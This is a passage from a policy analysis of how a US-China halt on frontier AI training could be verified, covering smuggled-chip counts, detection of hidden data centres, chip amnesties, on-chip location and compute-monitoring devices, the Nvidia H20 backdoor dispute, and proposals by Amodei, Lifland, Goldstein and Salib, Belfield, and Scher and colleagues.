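| Undeclared H100s | Time to complete the run |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5 years |
| 46,000 | 1 year |
| 140,000 | 4 months |
| 290,000 | 8 weeks |
| 660,000 | 25 days |
| 1.6 million | 10 days |

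To be sure that China could not secretly finish such a run within a year, inspectors would have to keep its undeclared stock below about 46,000 chips, or 2.5 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of China's total. Epoch AI's range for that total is 1.3 million chips wide, nearly 30 times the 46,000-chip limit.

These times are too short for scattered chips. Chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, which is much slower between cities than within one building. Sellers told reporters of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many sellers handled only dozens. Smuggled chips also come in several generations, which are hard to combine efficiently, and their owners are already using many of them for other work. If Beijing could gather only half of 140,000 chips and got half the normal output from those, the run would take 16 months instead of four.

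However, some large lots of chips would take little effort to gather. Cloud companies and their brokers have allegedly diverted tens of thousands of chips at a time, and a government could order companies to pool their chips. A fixed stock of hidden chips also becomes more useful as algorithms improve.

A strict halt would make counting chips harder, because small numbers of hidden chips could break its limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A thousand hidden H100s could pass 10^24 in 33 days, though a single run of that size would not produce a frontier model. The proposal would also ban groups of more than 16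 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need nearly six years to reach 10^24 operations but only three weeks to reach 10^22.

### Whether the count would be easier without controls

Without the controls, China would own more chips, but Nvidia and its customers would have recorded the sales openly. If China had 5 million H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of them to keep the unexplained stock below 46,000. With the controls, China has perhaps 1.9 million, and inspectors would have to account for 97.5 percent to stay below the same limit.

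The controls therefore loosen the tolerance but make the records much worse. Nvidia can say how many H20s it sold to each Chinese customer, and licences now show which companies may buy H200s. Inspectors could take those records to each buyer and ask to see the chips. They have no such list for smuggled chips. Legal sales would still leave some error, because Chinese buyers can resell chips within China and Huawei's output would remain uncertain.

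Lifting the controls now would not correct the records, because the smuggled chips are already in China. Easing the controls could only reduce further smuggling. Epoch AI could not tell whether the black market recovered after Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, because Beijing then restricted the chip.

The controls also matter to China, whose inspectors would have to count American chips. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the United States held half of it, 46,000 chips would be 0.4 percent of its total, so the American declaration would have to be 99.6 percent complete. That is easier than it sounds, because most American buyers had no reason to hide their purchases. But the American count would still have gaps. Some Chinese-owned companies in the United States have leased or sold advanced chips to firms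 in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

Enforcement gives Washington information it would not otherwise have. Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and the next month they inspected the company's site and interviewed its chief executive, according to Business Today. Prosecutors have since subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports. The Justice Department alleges that the defendants in the Super Micro case exchanged messages about where in China the servers were to go, which is information an opening count needs.

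Washington could use secret intelligence about smuggled chips to test a Chinese declaration. Suppose it had located 50 Chinese sites with smuggled chips, and China's declaration left out one such site in ten at random. The chance that all 50 would appear in the declaration is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Beijing could not safely omit many sites without knowing which ones Washington had found. The test loses its value once Washington publishes what it knows, because Beijing would declare the chips named in court. Cases that prosecutors bring to trial are therefore less useful for verification than those that intelligence agencies keep secret.

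In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department alleges that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouses, first for the manufacturer's auditors and later for a Commerce Department inspection, when the real servers had already gone to China. During a halt, a country could remove chips from a declared site and leave replicas behind, so inspectors would have to check that the machines worked as well as count them.

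### Finding hidden data centres

Large numbers of chips are hard to hide while running because they use a lot of electricity and give off almost all of it as heat. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that including its server, networking and cooling. A site with 140,000 of them would draw about 200 megawatts. A group of 5,000, the size that Scher and Thiergart think could contribute to a forbidden run, would draw about 7 megawatts. Sixteen would draw 22 kilowatts, which is too little to detect by satellite.

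*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 monitoring and enforcement methods, rates power monitoring as ready for finding large groups of chips. Infrared images can also reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. Neither method can tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training with 95 percent accuracy from data collected inside a data centre, but they have not systematically tested it against operators who try to deceive it.

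Even an accurate remote detection method would produce many false alarms. Suppose China had 1,000 large sites that might hide forbidden training, that five of them did, and that the method was right 95 percent of the time. It would flag nearly all of the five, but also about 50 sites with no forbidden training, so fewer than one in ten flags would be correct. A flag alone would therefore be a poor basis for accusing Beijing of cheating, but 55 sites are few enough for inspectors to visit if the agreement allowed inspections on demand.

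A government planning breakout could avoid large sites by dividing 46,000 chips among nine sites of about 5,000 each and trying to link them. The links would slow the run and add traffic that inspectors or intelligence agencies might notice. The government might do better to put the chips in data centres it had already declared for other work, where the extra heat would attract less attention. But inspectors there could compare the electricity bill with the declared number of chips.

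Insiders could also reveal hidden chips, since a secret training run would need engineers, electricians and suppliers. Scher and colleagues propose combining whistleblower reports with supply-chain records, intelligence, power monitoring and on-demand inspections. CNAS has recommended that Congress reward people who report export violations, modelled on a financial regulator's programme that has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Such rewards would probably draw more reports from Singapore or Taiwan than from China, where an employee who helped foreign inspectors might face prison unless Beijing had agreed to protect informants.

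### An amnesty for undeclared chips

Washington could offer an amnesty for a fixed period, promising not to prosecute the buyers of smuggled chips or put them on the Entity List. The companies would keep the chips but have to allow inspections. Beijing might have to make a similar promise to companies that had bought foreign chips against its wishes.

An amnesty should appeal to companies that bought chips for business. Many seem to have done so, and one $120 million order came from a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The halt would also give these companies more reason to declare their chips. A company can now run smuggled chips without breaking Chinese law, but under rules like those of Scher and colleagues, an unmonitored cluster would be illegal in China too. A company that declared its chips could keep using them for permitted work.

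An amnesty would do little about a government that wanted to keep chips for breakout, and even a successful one might leave too many undeclared. At Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips, owners would have to declare about 93 percent to leave fewer than 46,000 undeclared. If they declared 80 percent, about 132,000 would remain, enough for the large run in about four months if someone could gather them. An amnesty would therefore need to be combined with intelligence and inspections, which would then have far fewer chips to look for.

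Smugglers who expected an amnesty might also buy more chips before it began. Washington could limit the amnesty to chips that had reached China before the announcement. Serial numbers and Nvidia's records would show when each chip was made and who first bought it, but not when it reached China.

Declaring serial numbers would help prosecutors trace the sellers, so brokers in Taiwan, Singapore and the United States would have a reason to press their customers to stay silent. Forgiving the sellers as well would remove that pressure, but Congress is unlikely to welcome it while some of them are on trial. A neutral body could instead collect the serial numbers and give Washington only the totals. The United States could also send that body a secret list of smuggled chips it had already traced, and learn how many of them the Chinese companies had declared, but not which ones.

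Chinese companies would still have to trust the next American president to honour the promise, since he could put them on the Entity List for something else. Washington could test their response before any halt by offering a trial amnesty for the A100, the H100's predecessor. The A100 matters less for large training runs, so Washington would concede little. If owners declared roughly as many A100s as researchers think smugglers moved, the estimates and the amnesty would both look more reliable. A low number would be harder to interpret, because the estimates could be too high or the companies might not trust the offer.

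## Whether both sides could trust the monitoring devices

After the initial count, inspectors would need to know that the declared chips stay where they are and do only permitted work. Features built into the chips could report some of this between visits, but undeclared chips would not have them. The same features would help Washington enforce its export controls, and Beijing already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain them.

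### How a location check works

A location check relies on the time signals take to travel. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. In a millisecond, a signal in optical fibre can travel about 100 kilometres and back. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

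Scher and Thiergart think the key is the main weakness. A smuggler who extracted it could load it onto a computer in Singapore, which would then respond in place of a chip in China. Chips also stop responding when unplugged, so officials would still have to visit sites where that happened.

Export officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in, which is hard to establish near a border. If a server in Hanoi accepted any chip that replied within 5 milliseconds, it could also accept one in Nanning, just over 300 kilometres away in China. Inspectors checking a halt would need to locate chips much more precisely, because an operator could move them to a hidden building across town. They would need a sealed timing device inside the data centre, or cameras and visits. A location check also does not reveal who is using the chips over the internet.

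### Checking what a chip computes

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposed way to check the work as well. An extra "guarantee processor" would sit between an AI chip and everything it connects to, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. In a halt, it could work like this:

1. The processor counts the chip's operations and records which other chips it exchanges data with.
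2. It signs the totals with its own secret key.
3. The operator gives inspectors the signed totals and a register of the work the chips did.
4. Inspectors check that the totals match the register and that no linked group of chips passed the limit. If they have doubts, the processor can compare the chip's memory with the declared work.

A device that only verifies compliance leaves the operator free to break the rules and stop reporting, so other governments must be ready to retaliate. A device that enforces the rules could block large training runs, or stop the chip unless its operating licence is regularly renewed. Whoever issued the licences could then switch off another country's data centres by withholding renewals.

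Ansari describes three ways to build such a meter. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The flexHEG design puts everything in one guarded processor, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest method reuses the H100's existing debugging counters, but an operator could tamper with them through the chip's firmware.

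None of these devices is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work began now, they would be common between 2032 and 2034, by which time China may depend much less on American chips. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

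### Who has to trust the device

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on flexHEGs for a British government research agency, points out that a device for unilateral export controls does not need to be trusted internationally. Washington would only have to believe that Chinese buyers could not defeat it. A treaty device would have to satisfy both governments. The monitoring government must believe that the operator cannot fake the reports, and the monitored government must believe that the device sends only what the treaty allows and has no hidden off switch.

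Aarne and Petrie add that openness would help even if one country imposed the device unilaterally, because buyers are more willing to accept a device they understand. Nvidia's experience in 2025 supports this.

### The H20 backdoor dispute

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised to license H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature, but it did not describe any test of an H20.

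The regulator had some grounds for concern about future chips. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, and the White House's AI Action Plan had just recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested using Chinese-made ones for sensitive posts.

Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a hard-wired off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." It used the Clipper Chip as a warning. That US government encryption device from 1993 gave officials a way to read messages, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia distinguished hard-wired switches from optional software that the customer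 controls.

The summons itself carried no penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely fine at no more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The greater threat was a formal security review. After the American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying its products. Beijing put less formal pressure on Nvidia, discouraging companies from using the H20 within two weeks of the summons, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

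Beijing also wanted to protect Huawei's sales, so the summons does not show how much its officials feared a backdoor. But they did not need proof of a backdoor to use the possibility against American chips, and they could do the same to a treaty device from an American company.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tracking

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges. The House committee on China said the bill would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it would not force companies to add tracking or remote shutdown.

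The committee's text supports ZDNet Korea's reporting. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and counts periodic on-site audits as one. Rehman, a blogger who stresses that she has no legal training, objects that audits have to be random or at short notice, because otherwise a smuggler can rearrange a site before the auditors arrive. The replica servers in the Super Micro case support her objection.

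In July, Beijing denounced the plan to add this and two other chip bills to the defence act (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). According to Eastland, the version awaiting a vote in December still accepts inventory monitoring as an alternative to location tracking, so Commerce will decide how intrusive the requirement will be.

The industry's main objection has weakened. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Foster's account, if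 true, would support the Chinese regulator's claim that the technology was within reach, but it would not show that the H20 contained it.

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software lets Nvidia confirm the identity and location of chips during BIS audits. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). An open-source program on each server collects data without changing anything and sends it to Nvidia's cloud (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). Only the two newest generations of chips can also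 prove cryptographically that they are genuine, which excludes the H100 and H200.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers a little over 100,000 chips, probably around 1 percent of the world's AI computing power. It is not a hard-wired switch, so Nvidia has not broken its 2025 promise. But foreign neoclouds must now install it, a change that a Chinese regulator will probably notice. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

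### What monitoring gives away

Even a device with no backdoor could reveal too much about the country it monitors. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because states can agree to it only if some level of monitoring would reveal cheating without leaving them dangerously exposed. They found this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

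Monitoring data centres creates a severe secrecy problem, because the same chips can train a forbidden model one week and do a bank's or an army's work the next. Monitoring detailed enough to tell these uses apart exposes all of them.

| What inspectors learn | Why a halt needs it | How an adversary could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | To notice if they move | To choose targets for an attack |
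| How many there are and how busy | To rule out a hidden run | To estimate economic and military capacity |
| What passes between chips | To recognise training | To work out what customers are doing |
| Code, data and model weights | To settle doubtful cases | To copy the model |

Revealing the location of the largest sites costs little, since satellites can already detect their heat. Small and military sites have more to lose.

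The worked example suggests how much exposure from monitoring each country could tolerate. At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and even odds of winning, a halt is worth 25 to each country and racing is worth −10, so each would still prefer the halt if monitoring reduced the halt's value by less than 35. With 80 percent odds of an American win, the United States could tolerate a loss of only 5, while China could tolerate 65. A wider American lead could therefore make Washington harder to satisfy than Beijing, and American companies might resist Chinese devices more than Beijing resisted American ones. But the same exposure could also harm China more, since it would already have more to fear from the United States.

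FlexHEGs could ease the trade-off by reporting only a conclusion, such as that no run passed the limit. Aarne and Petrie imagine military data centres with no outside connection, from which only short statements of compliance emerge. Each government would then have to trust the device completely, because it could not see the evidence behind the statements.

### Designs that need less trust

Several kinds of design could make that trust easier.

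Both countries could start from security chips whose plans are public, such as OpenTitan, and have their own engineers examine them. Public plans do not remove all suspicion. Aarne and Petrie note speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that the two sides design some parts together from the beginning, with each justifying every choice. The enclosure would need this most, because there are mathematical methods for checking a chip's logic but no equally rigorous test for physical defences.

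**Joint manufacture.** Inspectors from both countries could watch the factory that makes the guarantee processors, and its machines could refuse any other design without their approval. A different party would test the finished devices, and customers would receive them at random. Inspectors would also take apart a sample of perhaps one in a thousand. If n devices contained a hidden flaw and inspectors always recognised it, the chance of catching at least one would be:

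1 − 0.999^n

If sampling has a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single flawed device, it has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 and a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one of 5,000, which is about the size of a group that could contribute to a forbidden run. One compromised device may be enough to steal a model, so sampling is much better at catching a government that plans to cheat on the halt than one that wants to use the monitoring to spy.

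Each country could supply a guarantee processor, and the device would accept a result only if both processors agreed. A false report would then require both countries to collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the cost of the security features from, say, 5 percent to 10 percent. In their version, the device locks if the processors disagree, so a country could shut down the other's chips by hiding a fault in its own processor. It would be safer for a disagreement to trigger an inspection instead.

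China could build the protective cases for American chips, and the United States could build those for Chinese chips, since each would want a case that the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie would not have the two countries make each other's processors, because a hidden flaw in a processor might let one country restrict the other's computing.

**Devices outside the chip.** Inspectors could attach a separate processor to existing chips, watch the chips with sealed cameras, or rerun a sample of declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Nvidia and Huawei would not have to redesign their chips. An operator could unplug a suspect device without losing the chip, although inspectors would want an explanation. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order" because it would handle both countries' secrets.

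Ansari argues that these designs don't have to be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

### What a treaty could reuse

Jeffrey Ding warned that relying on devices inside chips would undermine cooperation on safety, and the H20 dispute makes his warning look stronger. The Chinese regulator acted because of a bill that had not passed and features that Nvidia denied its chips had. If American chips report to BIS for several years, Chinese officials will be slow to believe that a similar device is there to verify a treaty.

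A treaty would need new devices. Aarne and Petrie expect commercial security features to fall short, because chipmakers rush products to market and tie the features to their own proprietary systems. But a treaty could reuse knowledge of how to protect keys, time replies and detect tampering, and export rules give companies a reason to pay for that work. In June 2026, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, which develop location technology, told congressional leaders that better verification would lead to more chip sales and faster export approvals, according to Sputnik, which cited NBC. The companies would profit from the bill, which is a reason to discount their forecast but also shows that the engineering can be profitable.

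Export rules would still put the features on only some of the chips that a halt would have to cover. The Chip Security Act applies to American chips sent abroad, but not to chips inside the United States or to the Chinese chips that now dominate China's market. Huawei is unlikely to copy a device that Beijing regards as an American spying tool.

The harm from the export rules will depend on what the devices can do. A location report gives Washington information, but a remote off switch would give it control over Chinese computing, which China would find much harder to forgive. Washington could limit the damage by keeping off switches out of exported chips and publishing how its location checks work. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is partly transparent, since Chinese engineers can read the open-source program but cannot see what Nvidia does with the data.

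The two governments could also develop monitoring devices for a treaty separately from the export rules. Each could install a jointly designed add-on processor in one of its data halls and let the other's engineers try to defeat it. Neither would have to agree to a halt first.

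## Proposals that make chip access part of a halt agreement

If China signed a halt agreement that included inspections, amnesties and monitoring devices, Washington would have to decide what to do with its chip controls. Some published plans would keep the controls whatever China agreed to, one would hold further restrictions in reserve as a threat, and others would let countries that accept inspectors buy chips.

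### Keeping the controls throughout

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) rejects a halt and proposes pacing AI progress through three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic has begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger.

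Coordination with China would have four levels, according to The New Indian Express and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*:

1. A ban on AI help with biological weapons.
2. Tests of powerful models before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.
4. A full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

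None of these levels would bring China any chips. Amodei expects a wider American lead over the next three to five years to leave more room to negotiate limits later. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), described the aim as coordinating with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also asked Congress to pass the three chip bills in the defence act. Amodei's plan is close to McGuire's, but Amodei also wants American companies to slow down.

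Aditya Sinha objected in The New Indian Express that Amodei was asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. In the September essay, he counted three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Chinese critics made a similar complaint.

The two aims are partly compatible. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. If American companies held each new model back for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would have about six months less material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. But such delays would not slow progress inside the American companies, so ChinaTalk does not count them as pacing.

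Cutting the companies' compute would slow them, and ChinaTalk expects this to use up only part of the lead. By the rough measure used earlier, giving up a quarter of American compute would shorten the lead by 2.4 months, and giving up half would shorten it by 5.8. The United States could therefore slow down a little and stay ahead, but a deep cut would use up nearly the whole lead.

Amodei would keep any slowdown within the US lead over China because he fears that Chinese projects that pulled ahead could dominate democracies militarily, according to Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows. Amodei proposes,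 among other things, waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. In the group's model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If Lifland is right about the time needed, Amodei's plan depends on an agreement with China but gives Beijing little reason to sign one.

Lifland would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. In Kydd's terms, the pause would be a costly signal, since a government bent on dominance would hate to make it. The pause would also be short, since Scher and colleagues estimate that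 a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

The Center for American Progress avoids the question of chips. Before the September 2026 dialogue, it proposed five results for the two governments to aim for:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", which would trigger steps to slow development
- a regular working group on pacing
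- a commitment to publish research on aligning and controlling AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents

It advised the negotiators not to spend all their time on distillation and export controls. It expects self-interest to bring progress. It argues that the Communist Party probably fears an uncontrolled American model more than an uncontrolled Chinese one, because the Party thinks it has its own companies under control. The summit produced the incident channel and the dialogue but not the definition, on which any later limit would depend.

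An incident channel also works only if both sides use it. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that Chinese progress is the problem. The summary of the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests that after a major incident at home, China might close itself off, as it did with COVID-19, instead of sharing what had happened.

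### Threatening to throttle

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (Lawfare, 2026) starts from the claim that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Under that deal, Washington would give up throttling, which presumably means cutting off the compute that Chinese developers need, and both countries would pace themselves.

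A threat of controls that Washington never carries out puts pressure on Beijing without weakening the American interest in a halt. Controls already in force can weaken that interest, as in the worked example, where controls that raised the American odds to 80 percent made Washington prefer to race at a 10 percent risk.

The threat works only if throttling is much more likely after a refusal than after a deal. Let q be the chance Beijing assigns to throttling if it refuses, and r the chance if it accepts. Throttling would cost China 30 either way, so refusing costs China:

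5 + 30 × (q − r)

If Beijing puts q at 80 percent and r at 50, refusing leaves it 14 worse off. Beijing has reason to set r high, because at a 10 percent risk Washington would do better to take the deal and throttle anyway. Washington's promise becomes believable only if the risk is above about 18 percent, because Washington then prefers the halt even with a large lead. Goldstein and Salib's exchange would therefore work best with an American government that was visibly worried about AI.

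China may be much less worried. Kyle Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off, partly because they have so little compute, and that policymakers seem to agree. If Beijing put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent, racing at even odds would be worth 44 to China and a halt 25, so fear alone would not lead it to sign. The threat of throttling could, but only if throttling were at least 63 percentage points more likely after a refusal than after a deal. This is a strong argument for pressure, but it also demands a lot of American credibility. Chan's explanation suggests that restricting compute further could also make the danger seem even more remote to Beijing.

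Washington must also still have some chip access it can restrict. It could stop H200 sales, enforce the rule on rented chips more strictly or press allies to withhold more chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act would direct officials to seek those equipment restrictions before anyone has told Beijing what it could do to prevent them.

### Selling chips to countries that accept inspectors

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each country would regulate its own frontier developers, for example by requiring risk assessments before large training runs. An International AI Agency would certify the national rules, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would grow in phases:

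1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a registry.
2. Sellers record every change of owner, and auditors check chips at random.
3. Chips carry built-in security features.
4. The chip rules reinforce the agency's own monitoring of AI developers.

The Secure Chips Agreement would turn the export controls into a general rule with a published condition for getting chips. Beijing would then know what it had to do, which no American official has told it so far. The obvious penalty for a breach would be the loss of further imports. Belfield thought chip exporters would have more leverage than nuclear exporters have under the nuclear treaty. Each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies.

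China fits the scheme less well than most countries. An import ban doesn't affect chips that a country makes at home, and Chinese suppliers already dominate the Chinese market. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies do frontier training in a joint project, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase. Beijing would probably see that as the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib say it will refuse. It similarly called the nuclear treaty discriminatory for two decades.

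Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, the founding members of its executive council. Each could verify compliance independently, and together they would draw other countries in. The coalition would use export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies to stop AI development from spreading. Because China would help run these controls, American controls aimed at China would presumably have to end or become joint ones. If a country persisted with AI development, the coalition could use sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt the project.

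The halt would require large sacrifices from both countries. The ceiling of 10^24 operations for a training run is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, so Chinese developers could not repeat that run. The coalition would also ban some research into better algorithms, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks. Both countries could still use current AI that the coalition considered safe.

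Chips would be worth much more to China under Belfield's agreement than under the one Scher and colleagues propose. Belfield would allow large training runs with approval, and he projected that a run in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, more than Huawei would make that year even in Epoch AI's optimistic case. Under Scher and colleagues' ceiling, a thousand H100s would be enough for the largest legal run. China would still want chips for running models, but a strict halt makes chip access a much less valuable reward for joining.

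In the table, entries in italics are inferences from each plan's aims.

| Plan | China gives up | China gets | Controls on signing | First move | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | From AI help with bioweapons up to, possibly, all frontier training | Matching American limits | Stay, and tighten | American companies admit evaluators | *American companies stop pacing* |
| Lifland | Fast AI development | An American pause, then a joint slowdown | *No tightening unless talks fail* | United States pauses | *United States resumes slowly and tries to slow China* |
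| Center for American Progress | Some secrecy about incidents and safety research | The same from the United States | Stay, largely outside the talks | United States briefs China on the Hugging Face incident | *Talks lapse* |
| Goldstein and Salib | Unrestrained development | A mutual slowdown without permanent second place | *Washington holds off on throttling* | *Washington makes the threat* | *Washington throttles* |
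| Belfield | Unregulated frontier training | Advanced chips | Certified countries can import | *China adopts rules and seeks certification* | China loses imports |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 operations, some research | A verified American halt, a share in running the coalition | *Joint controls replace American ones* | *Both, in stages* | Sanctions, then disruption |

### A staged exchange of declared chips for licences

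Washington has already let China buy chips without asking for limits on AI in return. Trump allowed the H200 sales six weeks after winning a trade truce without offering chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). According to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026), Trump negotiated over the H20 with Nvidia's chief executive, who got the government's share of the revenue reduced from 20 percent to 15.

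A real exchange could start with the count of chips that any halt needs. Suppose Washington licensed one H200 for every five chips that China declared and inspectors confirmed:

1. The two governments agree which chips count and set a cut-off date. Chips that arrive later earn nothing.
2. China declares 300,000 chips, with serial numbers and locations. The United States declares the same share of its own stock.
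3. Each side's inspectors visit the other's sites and run a test program on a sample of the chips.
4. Washington licenses 60,000 H200s for delivery to inspected sites only.
5. The two sides repeat the exchange every three months. The limit on training takes effect after the third round, when inspectors have counted nearly half the chips.

If China has about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate, it would finish in the seventh round and earn 380,000 H200s. The whole process would take 21 months, so if it began in March 2027, it would end about a month before Trump leaves office.

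China's easiest way to cheat would be to declare its legal chips first. About 1.2 million of its H100-equivalents are legal imports or Chinese-made, so it could get licenses for 240,000 H200s and then stall without revealing any smuggled chips. Washington could prevent this by licensing H200s only in return for information it does not already have. If it licensed none for chips in Nvidia's sales records and one for every two smuggled chips, China would get licenses for 330,000 H200s by declaring all 660,000 smuggled chips. That would reward the companies that broke the rules, which Congress would strongly oppose, and it would work only with an amnesty.

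The cut-off date matters for a similar reason. Without it, each licensed chip would count towards the next declaration and earn a licence for a fifth of another, so the total reward would grow from 380,000 chips to 475,000. Announcing a future date would also set off a rush to smuggle chips in before it, so the date should be in the past. It would still be hard to prove when a chip arrived.

Washington could stall less visibly than Beijing. It could review licences slowly, or add a new restriction for some other reason, as it did with rented chips during the trade truce. It could put a company on the Entity List soon after the company had declared its stock of chips. American data centre owners might refuse to admit Chinese inspectors, and the government might be slow to compel them. Delay alone would shrink the reward while large training runs continued, because the compute used in those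 runs grows so fast that the same chips would supply only about a quarter as large a share of a frontier run's compute a year later.

Washington could fix some of these problems by shipping each round's chips to a warehouse in a third country before inspections began. A neutral official could then release them once the inspectors had reported. Licences could also take effect automatically unless Washington gave a reason for refusing them within 30 days.

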